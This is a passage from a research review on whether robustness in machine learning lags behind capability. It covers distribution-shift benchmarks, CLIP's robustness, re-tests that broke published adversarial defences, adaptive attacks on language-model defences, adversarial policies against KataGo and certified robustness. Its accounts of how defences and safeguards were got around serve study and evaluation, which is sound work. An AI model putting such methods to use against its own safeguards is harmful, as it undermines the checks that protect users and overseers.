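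A model with positive $\rho$ isn't necessarily useful, because a method could raise $\rho$ while lowering accuracy on both the original and the shifted data. Taori and colleagues therefore also measured relative robustness, which is how much a method changes a given model's accuracy on the shifted data.

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 settings. Some settings used synthetic shifts, such as blur or adversarial changes to the pixels, and others used natural shifts, meaning unmodified photographs from a different source. Accuracy on the original ImageNet test predicted accuracy on the rebuilt one almost perfectly ($r^2$ of 1.00). For ObjectNet, which shows household objects at odd angles and against random backgrounds, $r^2$ was 0.95.

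Eighty-six of the models used a method meant to increase robustness, such as adversarial training or special alterations to the training images. Most of these methods gave little or no effective robustness on natural shifts. Success on synthetic tests also did not predict success on natural ones. Across the non-standard models, effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet test had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to attacks.

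This doesn't fit well with a simple version of the effort explanation. Researchers had put plenty of work into robustness methods, and the methods helped on the tests they were designed for, but the benefits didn't carry over beyond those tests.

Adversarial training helped on one kind of natural shift. Two of the tests use groups of nearly identical video frames and score the model on the frame it handles worst in each group. Adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on one test and 4.9 on the other. Both tests measure the worst case among small changes, which is close to what adversarial training prepares a model for. But the models' relative robustness averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points, because the training had reduced their ordinary accuracy so much.

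Training on more varied data was the only approach that helped across several natural shifts, and in 2020 the gains were small. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, a model trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points. One trained on 300 million images from a Google collection scored −0.23, slightly below the trend line, so a large amount of data evidently wasn't enough by itself.

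### How general is the straight line?

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested for the same pattern across more than 3,000 models and a wider range of shifts. The models included modern neural networks and much older methods, such as copying the label of the most similar training image. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that a straight line accounts for, after a rescaling similar to log-odds.

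| Training data | Shifted test | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Another rebuilt test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | The original test images with added fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | The rebuilt test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, models pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 | 66 |
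| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

Changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more images from the same source moved it along the line relating standard accuracy to accuracy on shifted data, but not off it. For these shifts, ordinary progress therefore raises accuracy on the shifted data fairly reliably. A gap remains because the line lies below the one on which the two scores would be equal.

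The relation fails on some shifts, including one where failure would matter a lot. In Camelyon17, models judge whether a small patch of tissue contains a tumour. The shifted test uses slides from a hospital absent from the training data, and hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is no better than chance, to 95%. Miller and colleagues still found a large spread after averaging ten training runs for each model. Altering the training images more aggressively reduced the spread but did not remove it.

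Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also broke the pattern, although adding fog did not. Dividing the wildlife photographs differently into training and test sets broke it too.

Models with higher accuracy on ordinary data can even do worse on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), a reply to *Accuracy on the Line*, combines two common defects in training data: wrong labels and misleading clues. In one experiment, the clue was the colour of handwritten digits, which matched the right answer less often in the shifted test. Models with higher ordinary accuracy also did better on the shifted test when few training labels were wrong, but did worse when many were. A similar reversal occurred with satellite images, but not if training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong labels.

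The researchers added these defects deliberately, so the experiments don't show how often the reversal happens in practice. But together with the Camelyon17 results, they are a good reason to test a medical classifier at the hospital that will use it instead of relying on a trend from ImageNet.

### What made CLIP more robust

CLIP improved on the old trend line by much more than earlier models had. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images from the web, each paired with text. It can classify a photograph "zero-shot", meaning without training on ImageNet's labelled examples, by comparing the image with a written description of each class. CLIP models lost about 6 points of accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet test, compared with about 12 for most ImageNet models.

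CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in many ways, any of which might explain its robustness. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested five possible causes in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022): the number of training images, their variety, the use of text during training, the use of text during testing, and the loss function, which rewards the model for matching images with their captions.

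To isolate the effect of text, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They then trained one model on the images and text, as OpenAI had trained CLIP, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. Both followed roughly the same trend as other ImageNet models, so learning from text hadn't made the first model more robust.

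Another experiment trained a network on 15 million captioned images, at first using only the images, then taught it classes by searching the captions for class names. The network matched the performance of CLIP's training method without using a language model. Earlier studies had found that removing training images at random lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness, so the size of the training set alone can't explain differences in effective robustness.

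That left the variety of the images as the main cause. Text still mattered indirectly, because it let OpenAI use a huge range of web images without paying people to sort them into classes.

The models trained on ImageNet captions were poor classifiers, with at most 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, and text might matter more in stronger models. But *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) reports that high-accuracy models that learned from text were less robust than ordinary classifiers when the quantity and diversity of data were held equal.

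Variety in training data is hard to measure with a single number. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) found that changing the mix of training data can raise CLIP's effective robustness. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) compared two large training collections and found that neither was better for every kind of visual change, so a developer can't just pick the most robust dataset.

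Unlike the records on attacked CIFAR-10 images, CLIP's gains came from a general-purpose model, without adversarial training or any other dedicated defence.

### Scores from 2019 to 2025

Researchers have tested models on several shifted versions of ImageNet for years. ImageNet-A contains ordinary photographs that an older classifier mislabeled, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions. The table compares three zero-shot models: the version of CLIP from the worked example, a Google model called BASIC, and Meta's *Perception Encoder* (2025).

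| Test | CLIP, 2021 | BASIC, 2021 | Perception Encoder, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 63.4% | 85.7% | 85.4% |
| ImageNet, rebuilt test | 56.0% | 80.6% | 80.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 31.4% | 85.6% | 92.6% |
| ImageNet-R | 69.2% | 95.7% | 96.5% |
| ObjectNet | 44.1% | 82.3% | 88.2% |

Accuracy rose fastest on ImageNet-A. In 2020, models weaker than the one used to select its images scored close to 0.5%, the accuracy expected from random guessing. A year later, BASIC scored 85.6%. On ImageNet-R, the best model without extra training data scored 57.8% in 2020, and the best scores have been above 95% since 2021.

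Between BASIC and Perception Encoder, error fell by about half on ImageNet-A and by a third on ObjectNet, while ordinary accuracy didn't improve, so robustness doesn't seem to lag in general. For comparison, the best defended model on the ImageNet leaderboard is only 62.12% accurate under attack.

Comparisons between the rows need some care. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, while ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R have 200 each and ObjectNet shares only 113 with ImageNet, so a model has fewer wrong answers to choose from on those three tests. Faulty labels also limit scores on ImageNet itself. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) reports that newer zero-shot models score 83% to 85% with the original labels but 91% to 93% on a cleaner version of the test, so about half of their apparent errors may come from flaws in the test. When faulty labels hold down the ImageNet score,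 a rising score on shifted data can look like a gain in robustness.

The rebuilt test has the same 1,000 classes as ImageNet, so it allows a fairer comparison. The formula from Recht and colleagues gives an effective robustness of 5.8 points for CLIP, 5.7 for BASIC and 5.6 for Perception Encoder. It is only approximate for the last two, whose ordinary accuracy is slightly above the range it was fitted to. Still, CLIP's training approach seems to have produced a single jump in effective robustness, and later models improved on the rebuilt test only about as much as their ordinary accuracy predicts.

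ImageNet-C, the test with blur, snow and other corruptions, has improved as well. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a model that learned from images without any text. Its corruption error was 19.6, the lowest of the models compared, while its predecessor DINOv2 scored 24.1. The new model also gained 10 points on ImageNet-R and almost 13 on ObjectNet, which is further evidence that robustness to these shifts doesn't require learning from text. (A classifier trained on ImageNet labels produced these scores, so they aren't comparable with the zero-shot results.)

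Some shifts remain difficult. Dollar Street contains photographs of household objects from homes around the world at different income levels. The largest version of Perception Encoder scores 62.3% on it, 26 points below its ObjectNet score. The smallest version scores 52.1%, so the gain from smallest to largest is 10 points on Dollar Street, compared with 16 on ObjectNet.

### Tests built from one model's mistakes

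Accuracy on ImageNet-A rose steeply partly because of how its creators chose the images. They collected labelled photographs from Flickr and other websites, ran a standard classifier, ResNet-50, on them, and kept only the ones it got wrong, so ResNet-50's accuracy started at zero.

A simple calculation shows what this does to later scores. Suppose an old model misclassifies a fraction $e$ of a large pool of photographs, and the test keeps only those. If a new model also misclassifies a fraction $s$ of the pool, counting only photographs that the old model got wrong, its score on the test is

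$$1 - \frac{s}{e}$$

Suppose the old model is right about 76% of 10,000 photographs and the new one about 85%. The 2,400 photographs the old model gets wrong become the test, so it scores 0%. The new model gets 1,500 of the 10,000 wrong. Even if all 1,500 are in the test, it gets the other 900 test photographs right and scores 37.5%. A 9-point gain on the full set therefore becomes a gain of at least 37.5 points on the test.

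The new model scores even higher if it makes some of its mistakes on examples outside the test. If its mistakes are unrelated to the old model's, it scores 85%, the same as on the original pool.

Taori and colleagues saw this effect clearly on ImageNet-A. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet scored close to chance on it. Above that level, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Shifted tests not filtered this way started with smaller drops, but later models closed the gap more slowly.

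The same can happen with language tests. Swag tests common sense with questions filtered to be hard for existing models. When it appeared, the best model scored 59%, compared with 85% for a human expert. Two months later, a new model, BERT, scored 86%.

Because of the filtering, ImageNet-A's low first score exaggerates how fragile models are in general, and the rapid rise that followed exaggerates how fast they become robust. ImageNet-A is therefore weak evidence on either side of the dispute about lagging scores. The rebuilt ImageNet test is much better evidence, because Recht and colleagues didn't choose its images according to any model's mistakes.

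### Are the old tests still unfamiliar?

ImageNet-R includes drawings, which are unfamiliar to a model trained only on photographs. But the web has many drawings, so newer models may do well on the benchmark simply because their training data contained similar pictures.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) started with the most obvious problem, near-duplicates of test images in the training data. LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million web images with text, contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test made of black-and-white sketches. ImageNet's own training set contained near-duplicates of only 0.04% of them.

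They then removed every training image that resembled a test sketch more closely than anything in ImageNet did, about 8.3 million in all, and trained a new CLIP model on the rest. Its accuracy on the sketches was 44.8%, down from 50.2%. A standard model trained on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary images, would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches. Close matches therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

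But the remaining data still contained millions of other drawings, so a model could learn what sketches look like in general without seeing one that resembled a test sketch. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues built a training set of 57 million photographs with almost no drawings or other renditions. To do this, they labelled 19,000 web images by hand and trained classifiers to separate natural photographs from renditions. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets. The table shows the average accuracy of CLIP models trained on different sets of 57 million images.

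| Training images | Accuracy on natural photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million of them replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When CLIP was trained without renditions, such as drawings and paintings, it lost more than half its accuracy on them but none on natural photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that training on web data "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new domains.

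The model trained only on photographs still kept CLIP's full effective robustness on ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and the rebuilt ImageNet test, so varied photographs do seem to help with new photographs, at least for the small models and datasets in this experiment. Someone who wants a program to recognise sketches won't care whether it learned from other sketches, but the distinction matters when a model is given data that its developers didn't think to collect.

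A test measures robustness to a shift only if the model's training data lacks that shift. As developers collect more of the web, their training data includes more of the shifts in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C. These benchmarks become closer to ordinary capability tests, and their scores rise for the same reasons as capability scores.

### New distortions

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tried to make images that even web-scale training data wouldn't contain. They found that LAION-400M had examples resembling ImageNet-C's noise, blur, weather and compression distortions, so they invented six stranger ones. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and another covers it with stickers showing parts of other images. The task has only 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair.

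The table shows how a large CLIP-based model scored before and after Li and colleagues trained it on images with these distortions. Before this training, it scored 99.8% on undistorted images.

| Distortion | Before training on the distortions | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Digital glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
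| Checkerboard of light and dark | 88.2% | 97.8% |

The new distortions produced an average gap of 43 points. The higher scores after training show that most of the distorted images still contained enough information to identify the object. They also show how quickly such a test stops measuring robustness once developers train on it.

Part of the gap comes from how the benchmark was designed. Li and colleagues set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a standard vision model would do no better than chance. They also chose the distortions after initial tests showed that models coped well with simpler ones. The low scores therefore partly reflect selection, as on ImageNet-A, although Li and colleagues didn't discard images that a model got right.

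Comparing models with people avoids much of this problem, because both faced the same distortions. Nineteen people classified images in a laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to view each one. The best models did far better than the best person on stickers, shapes and checkerboards, and about as well on the other three distortions. People did better than every model on the strongest vertical lines. More viewing time might have helped people, but only a few years earlier they had easily outperformed models on distorted images.

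People still do much better than models on attacked CIFAR-10 images. That contrast suggests that the remaining weakness of image models has more to do with deliberate attacks than with strange images in general. However, the models made quite different mistakes from people, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models sometimes used clues in the background.

More recent models still lose accuracy on unfamiliar versions of visual puzzles. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports results for 24 kinds of task, including jigsaws, paper folding and counting points, each with a familiar and an unfamiliar version.

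| Model | Familiar version | Unfamiliar version | Drop in points | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 80.6% | 12.0 | 1.10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.6% | 73.0% | 14.6 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.3% | 48.7% | 22.6 | 0.96 |

The stronger models seem much more robust when the drop in accuracy is measured in percentage points, but in log-odds all three models lose about the same amount, as they would if they lay on a single trend line with a slope near 1. On that reading, GPT-6 Astra does better on the unfamiliar puzzles because it is better at the puzzles generally, and its effective robustness is no higher than the other two models'. However, three models are too few to establish a trend. None of them had trained on either version of the puzzles, so the unfamiliar version may just be harder.

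## Do robustness gains survive attackers who adapt?

A model's score under attack is only an upper bound on its robustness, since a better attack can lower the score years after publication. Capability scores on a fixed test normally stand, even if researchers later correct a few labels or discover leaked answers.

One defence combined several networks and trained them to disagree with one another about the wrong classes, which was supposed to make them hard to fool together. Its inventors reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 1% of its range. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked the same networks again, and the accuracy fell as they gradually improved the attack.

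| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| The inventors' attack, with 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts at each image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| A few repeats of that attack | 0% |

The networks were the same in every row. They had never been robust, and the first attack had simply stopped too early.

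### Second tests of image defences

The first large correction came from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which re-examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed that their defences withstood an attacker who can inspect the whole model. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning they hid the gradient from the attacker without removing the model's mistakes. Six of those seven failed completely and the other failed partly.

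Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten digits, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually changes none of the digits, so an ordinary attack has no gradient to follow. Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding when they ran the model but used a smooth approximation of it to calculate the gradient. Accuracy fell from 50% to 0%.

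Other defences changed each image at random before classifying it. An attacker can counter this by averaging the gradient over many random changes. The inventors of one such defence had dismissed that attack as "computationally impossible". When Athalye and colleagues ran it, accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell from 32.8% to 0%.

The two defences that kept their claimed scores both used adversarial training.

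The share of new defences that researchers tested against adaptive attacks before publication rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But when Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 recent defences from major conferences, they got past every one. The researchers behind 12 of them replied and confirmed the results.

The table shows defences from both studies that have comparable scores on CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8/255.

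| Defence | Re-tested in | Claimed accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 2018 | 47% | 47% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans up images first | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| Error-correcting codes, a group of networks | 2020 | 57% | under 5% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 2020 | 50% | 0.16% |
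| Mixup inference, which blends in other images | 2020 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 2020 | 50% | 32% |
| Detectors trained on attacks | 2020 | 55% | 37% |

Most of the robustness that remained came from adversarial training, and the techniques added to it often reduced robustness. ME-Net, for example, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 32% accuracy, but the same network keeps over 40% with adversarial training alone. Blending images added almost nothing, since the model it was used with already scored 42.5%.

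Nearly all the inventors had tried adaptive attacks, but they missed these failures, many because they had reused an attack that worked on an earlier defence without changing it to suit their own. Others had built complicated attacks whose parts interfered with each other. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the inventors' own.

Some of the claims should have looked suspicious. The paper on error-correcting codes reported almost 40% accuracy when an attacker could change every pixel value by half its range. No classifier can beat chance against changes that large, so the attack used to test it must have been faulty.

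Croce and Hein ran a broader check with AutoAttack. Their largest group was 25 CIFAR-10 models with the 8/255 budget and no random component. The original papers claimed an average robust accuracy of 49.6% for these models, but it was 38.1% under AutoAttack. The median loss was only 4.0 points, so most of the difference comes from nine models that lost between 11.5 and 40 points. Six models with random components lost between 6 and 38 points under the same budget.

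The errors were worst near the top of the ranking, where people look for the state of the art. Of the 25 models, four of the five with the highest claimed scores got below 37% under AutoAttack, and all four were less robust than the 2018 model of Mądry and colleagues. This is predictable when models are ranked by claimed scores, because a defence can earn a high score through robustness or through its inventors' poor testing, and testing a defence poorly is much easier than making it robust.

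### How the corrections change the trend

The table below compares the conclusions suggested by these studies' claimed scores with what later tests found. All figures are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8/255. The last column comes from the RobustBench leaderboard.

| Year | Highest claim from that year | Same model after re-testing | Best re-tested score by year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 80% | 30% | 44.04% |
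| 2019 | 66.9% | 26.93% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 68.7% | 36.45% | 65.87% |

Re-testing lowers the scores but makes progress look faster, because the most inflated claim came first. The re-tested record rose by almost 22 points in two years and by nearly 30 by 2024. The claimed scores show robustness getting worse after 2018, and even the current record of 73.71% is below the 80% that thermometer encoding seemed to reach.

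This depends heavily on that one claim. If the history starts instead with the 47.04% that Mądry and colleagues reported, the corrections make progress look slower. Between 2018 and 2020, the highest claimed score then rises by 21.7 points, while the best corrected score among the models in Croce and Hein's study rises by only 15.5 points.

Neither version changes the evidence that robustness scores have lagged since 2021, because the RobustBench leaderboard never relied on claimed scores. A smaller bias may remain, since researchers have had more time to find weaknesses in the older models. If the newest scores are more likely to fall, real progress has been slightly slower than the leaderboard shows. As a rough guide to the size of this bias, an attack adapted to one of the top models lowered its score by about two points.

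AutoAttack doesn't always reveal how weak a defence is. It had already been run on four of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, and against two of those four it succeeded only partly, while their own attacks succeeded completely. Tramèr and colleagues also point out that for any fixed attack, someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it.

They concluded that no automatic tool could replace attacks designed by hand. Researchers have since tried to automate more of the work. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a program that chooses its own combination of attacks, instead of using the fixed four in AutoAttack. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether AI models can break published defences on their own. By March 2025, the models had reduced the accuracy of some defences to almost zero and made no difference to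 others. AI models have become much better programmers since then, so it may soon be practical to run adaptive tests on every new defence, which could lower many more published scores.

Language-model defences have had the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that adaptive attacks beat most of 12 published defences more than 90% of the time, although the papers introducing the defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence of progress unless the testers adapted their attacks to the new defence.

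### A superhuman Go program

These defences protected models that were often worse than people at the task. A system with far more than human ability might have fewer weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones.

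KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained an opponent to beat a fixed copy of it. The opponent could query KataGo's network on any position but couldn't inspect its internals. During a game, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The first opponent won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It was trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the opponent lost all 1,000 games.

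So they trained a new opponent against the defended version, and it found a different weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually rates its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before it loses the ring, sometimes only one move before. The new opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo, which searched 4,096 positions per move and played well above the best humans. Training the opponent took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

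The opponent plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs, who notice what it is doing and save their stones. But one of the researchers, an expert player, learned its strategy from the game records and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without computer help.

More search helped KataGo, much as longer reasoning helps some language models, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched 10 million positions per move. A search that large takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

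### Defending KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with the ring attack already under way. By May 2023, KataGo had improved enough to beat the original attacker in all 50 games while searching just 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo. The retrained attacker won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing a ring.

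*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence after much more training, along with two others. In the first, an attacker learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat the attacker, for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the network's design. The table shows how often attackers won. More search makes KataGo harder to beat, so the win rates are comparable only at similar levels of search.

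| Version of KataGo | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| Trained on known attacks, December 2023 | Ring, new variant | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on known attacks, December 2023 | New trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on known attacks, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Final attacker from the series | 65,536 | 42% |
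| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring, new variant | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. The original KataGo lost 82% of 50 games even when it searched a million positions per move. The May 2024 version lost 56% while searching far fewer positions. The newly trained attacker in the table won only 4% of games when its target searched 4,096 positions.

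But none of the defences stopped every new attack. The final attacker from the nine rounds used only 26% as much computing power as the KataGo it faced, and the newly trained one used less than 5%. Most of the successful attacks were further versions of the ring. People find these versions similar and equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had to learn each one separately. The vision transformer also had the weakness, even though its design was new and it had never trained on games by the older programs.

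Go ought to be a favourable case for the defender. KataGo plays far better than any human, so lack of ability can't explain its losses. The rules limit the attacker's moves. Resisting attacks is part of playing Go well, whereas in image classification robustness sometimes conflicts with accuracy. KataGo also faced an opponent in every training game, and an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that nobody can exploit.

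Flawed benchmarks can't explain these losses either, because a game has a clear winner, and the result doesn't depend on labels or a definition of harm. The losses are strong evidence against the hope that improving average ability eventually produces worst-case robustness.

The Go results are weaker evidence about how hard robustness is in general. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore the positions that would expose its mistakes. Other training methods, which have worked well in poker and the board game Stratego, might leave fewer weaknesses. The attackers could also practise against a fixed copy of KataGo for as long as they liked, which a company that monitors its users and updates its model wouldn't allow.

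The amount of effort put into defense may also matter. The developers initially used the ring positions in only 0.08% of practice games, partly to protect KataGo's ordinary strength. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think that a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, so a way to find attacks with less computing power could help.

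### Certified scores

Certified robustness offers a check on all of this. A certified score is a lower bound, so no later attack can reduce it.

One way to get a guarantee is to build a network with a known limit on its Lipschitz constant. Suppose a change of size $\delta$ in the image can move each class's score by at most $L\delta$, and the correct class leads the next one by $m$. The attacker can lower the leader by $L\delta$ and raise the other class by the same amount, so the lead shrinks by at most $2L\delta$. No change smaller than

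$$\frac{m}{2L}$$

can alter the answer. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, note that such a guarantee takes only one run of the network. An attack may take hundreds.

On easy problems, certified accuracy can come very close to accuracy under attack. Croce and Hein found that the model most resistant to attack on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, had been trained to give guarantees. Its certified accuracy was 93.32% and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within one point.

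Photographs are much harder. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports certified scores on CIFAR-10 for several earlier models, with limits on the overall size of the change. The table shows two of them.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL Large, 2022 | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL X-Large, 2023 | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |

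The LipNeXt models of January 2026 beat every earlier model in the comparison on every measure except certified accuracy at the largest perturbation budget on CIFAR-10, where AOL's 49.0% from 2022 remained the highest score. AOL's score comes with much lower clean accuracy, so newer models are better overall, but the best guarantee at that budget had not improved in more than three years. When the researchers made the LipNeXt models still larger and used extra training data, clean accuracy rose but certified accuracy fell.

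Other methods have made more progress. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 44.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a larger budget of 0.75, 5.2 points above the best earlier method in its comparison, with clean accuracy of 85.4%. On ImageNet, the method certified 32.7% of images at a budget of 1.5. It uses random noise, and such guarantees usually hold with very high probability rather than certainty.

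Certified scores are far below scores under attack. A budget of 108/255 is about 0.42, slightly smaller than the 0.5 that RobustBench uses for one of its CIFAR-10 leaderboards. The best model on that leaderboard keeps 87.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, 38 points more than AOL can guarantee at the smaller budget. In 2020, the best of the five models that Croce and Hein tested at a budget of 0.5 scored 72.91%. Accuracy under attack has risen by more than 14 points since then, while the best guarantee in the LipNeXt comparison did not improve after 2022.

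For the main budget of 8/255 per pixel value, researchers still mostly develop certified training on small networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses a seven-layer network to match recent work. The networks with record accuracy under attack are many times larger.

Brau and colleagues are more positive, describing a decade in which guarantees have moved closer to the robustness that networks show under attack. That may be true of the decade as a whole, since the first networks with guarantees were very limited. But recent scores have still improved slowly, and later corrections can't be the reason, because a score backed by a valid proof never has to be lowered.

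Certified scores improve slowly partly because of the methods of proof, so their slow progress doesn't prove that robustness itself is hard. A network may resist every possible attack on an image without anyone being able to prove it. *LiST* (2026) points out that the strict limits that make proofs possible also restrict what a network can learn.

A certificate also covers only the changes in its threat model. A guarantee against small pixel changes, for example, does not cover a sticker or a rotated image. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) describes a long cycle in which each defence blocks the last attack and the next attack gets around it, since an attacker needs only one undefended route.

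### Does it count as progress to make attacks expensive?

Many of these tests allow the attacker to see the whole model, make unlimited attempts and spend weeks on the problem. Real attackers have limited budgets, and companies can keep their models private and suspend suspicious accounts. On this view, a defence that makes an attack a hundred times more expensive is valuable even if the attack eventually works.

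Athalye and colleagues argue that, at least in research on image classifiers, a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second if both fail equally often. They consider it meaningless to limit an attacker to a few thousand steps when anyone with a computer can run more.

That argument is persuasive when a defence delays attackers by seconds, but less so when it delays them by months. If an attacker's attempts are independent, limiting their number directly limits the chance of success. Experts now need hours rather than minutes to defeat some deployed safeguards, an increase that would also deter many less skilled people. Wang and colleagues found that once KataGo had trained against their attacker, the attacker needed more computing power for each gain in win rate. They thought that much more of this training might make the computing power needed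 to exploit KataGo prohibitive.

But inventors have a poor record of estimating how much effort an attack on their own defence would take, as the "impossible" attack on random image changes showed. An increase in that effort counts as progress only if somebody has measured it with attackers who were trying to reduce it. Making attacks harder can also require much more computation from the defender. In the Go experiments, making KataGo search four times as many positions roughly quadrupled the computation needed to train an attacker. The attacker does that training once, while KataGo has to do the extra search on every move of every game.

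Finding an attack can also take much more effort than using it. Training the ring attacker took more than 2,200 days of computing on a single graphics processor, but a good human player could then learn the trick from game records. Other people have since used it against several leading Go programs. A defence stays hard to beat only if its developers notice new attacks and fix the weaknesses before the methods spread. KataGo's developers did this for the original ring attack, and Wang and colleagues then needed another 1,155 processor-days to train the next version of the attack.

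## Does reliability lag when nobody is attacking?

An agent that books flights can fail without anyone trying to fool it. It may handle a request correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday, or misunderstand a customer who words the request unusually. If agents are overcoming such failures as fast as their average scores rise, attackers are probably a major reason for the slow progress on altered images and jailbreaks, but if progress on these failures lags too, attackers can't be the whole cause.

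Tests on unfamiliar photographs involve no attacker either, and scores on many of them have kept up with ordinary accuracy. But the main study of agents found that overall reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy had risen steadily. In that study, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

### Twelve measures of reliability

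The study used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, work with files and reason over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the study used only the remaining 26.

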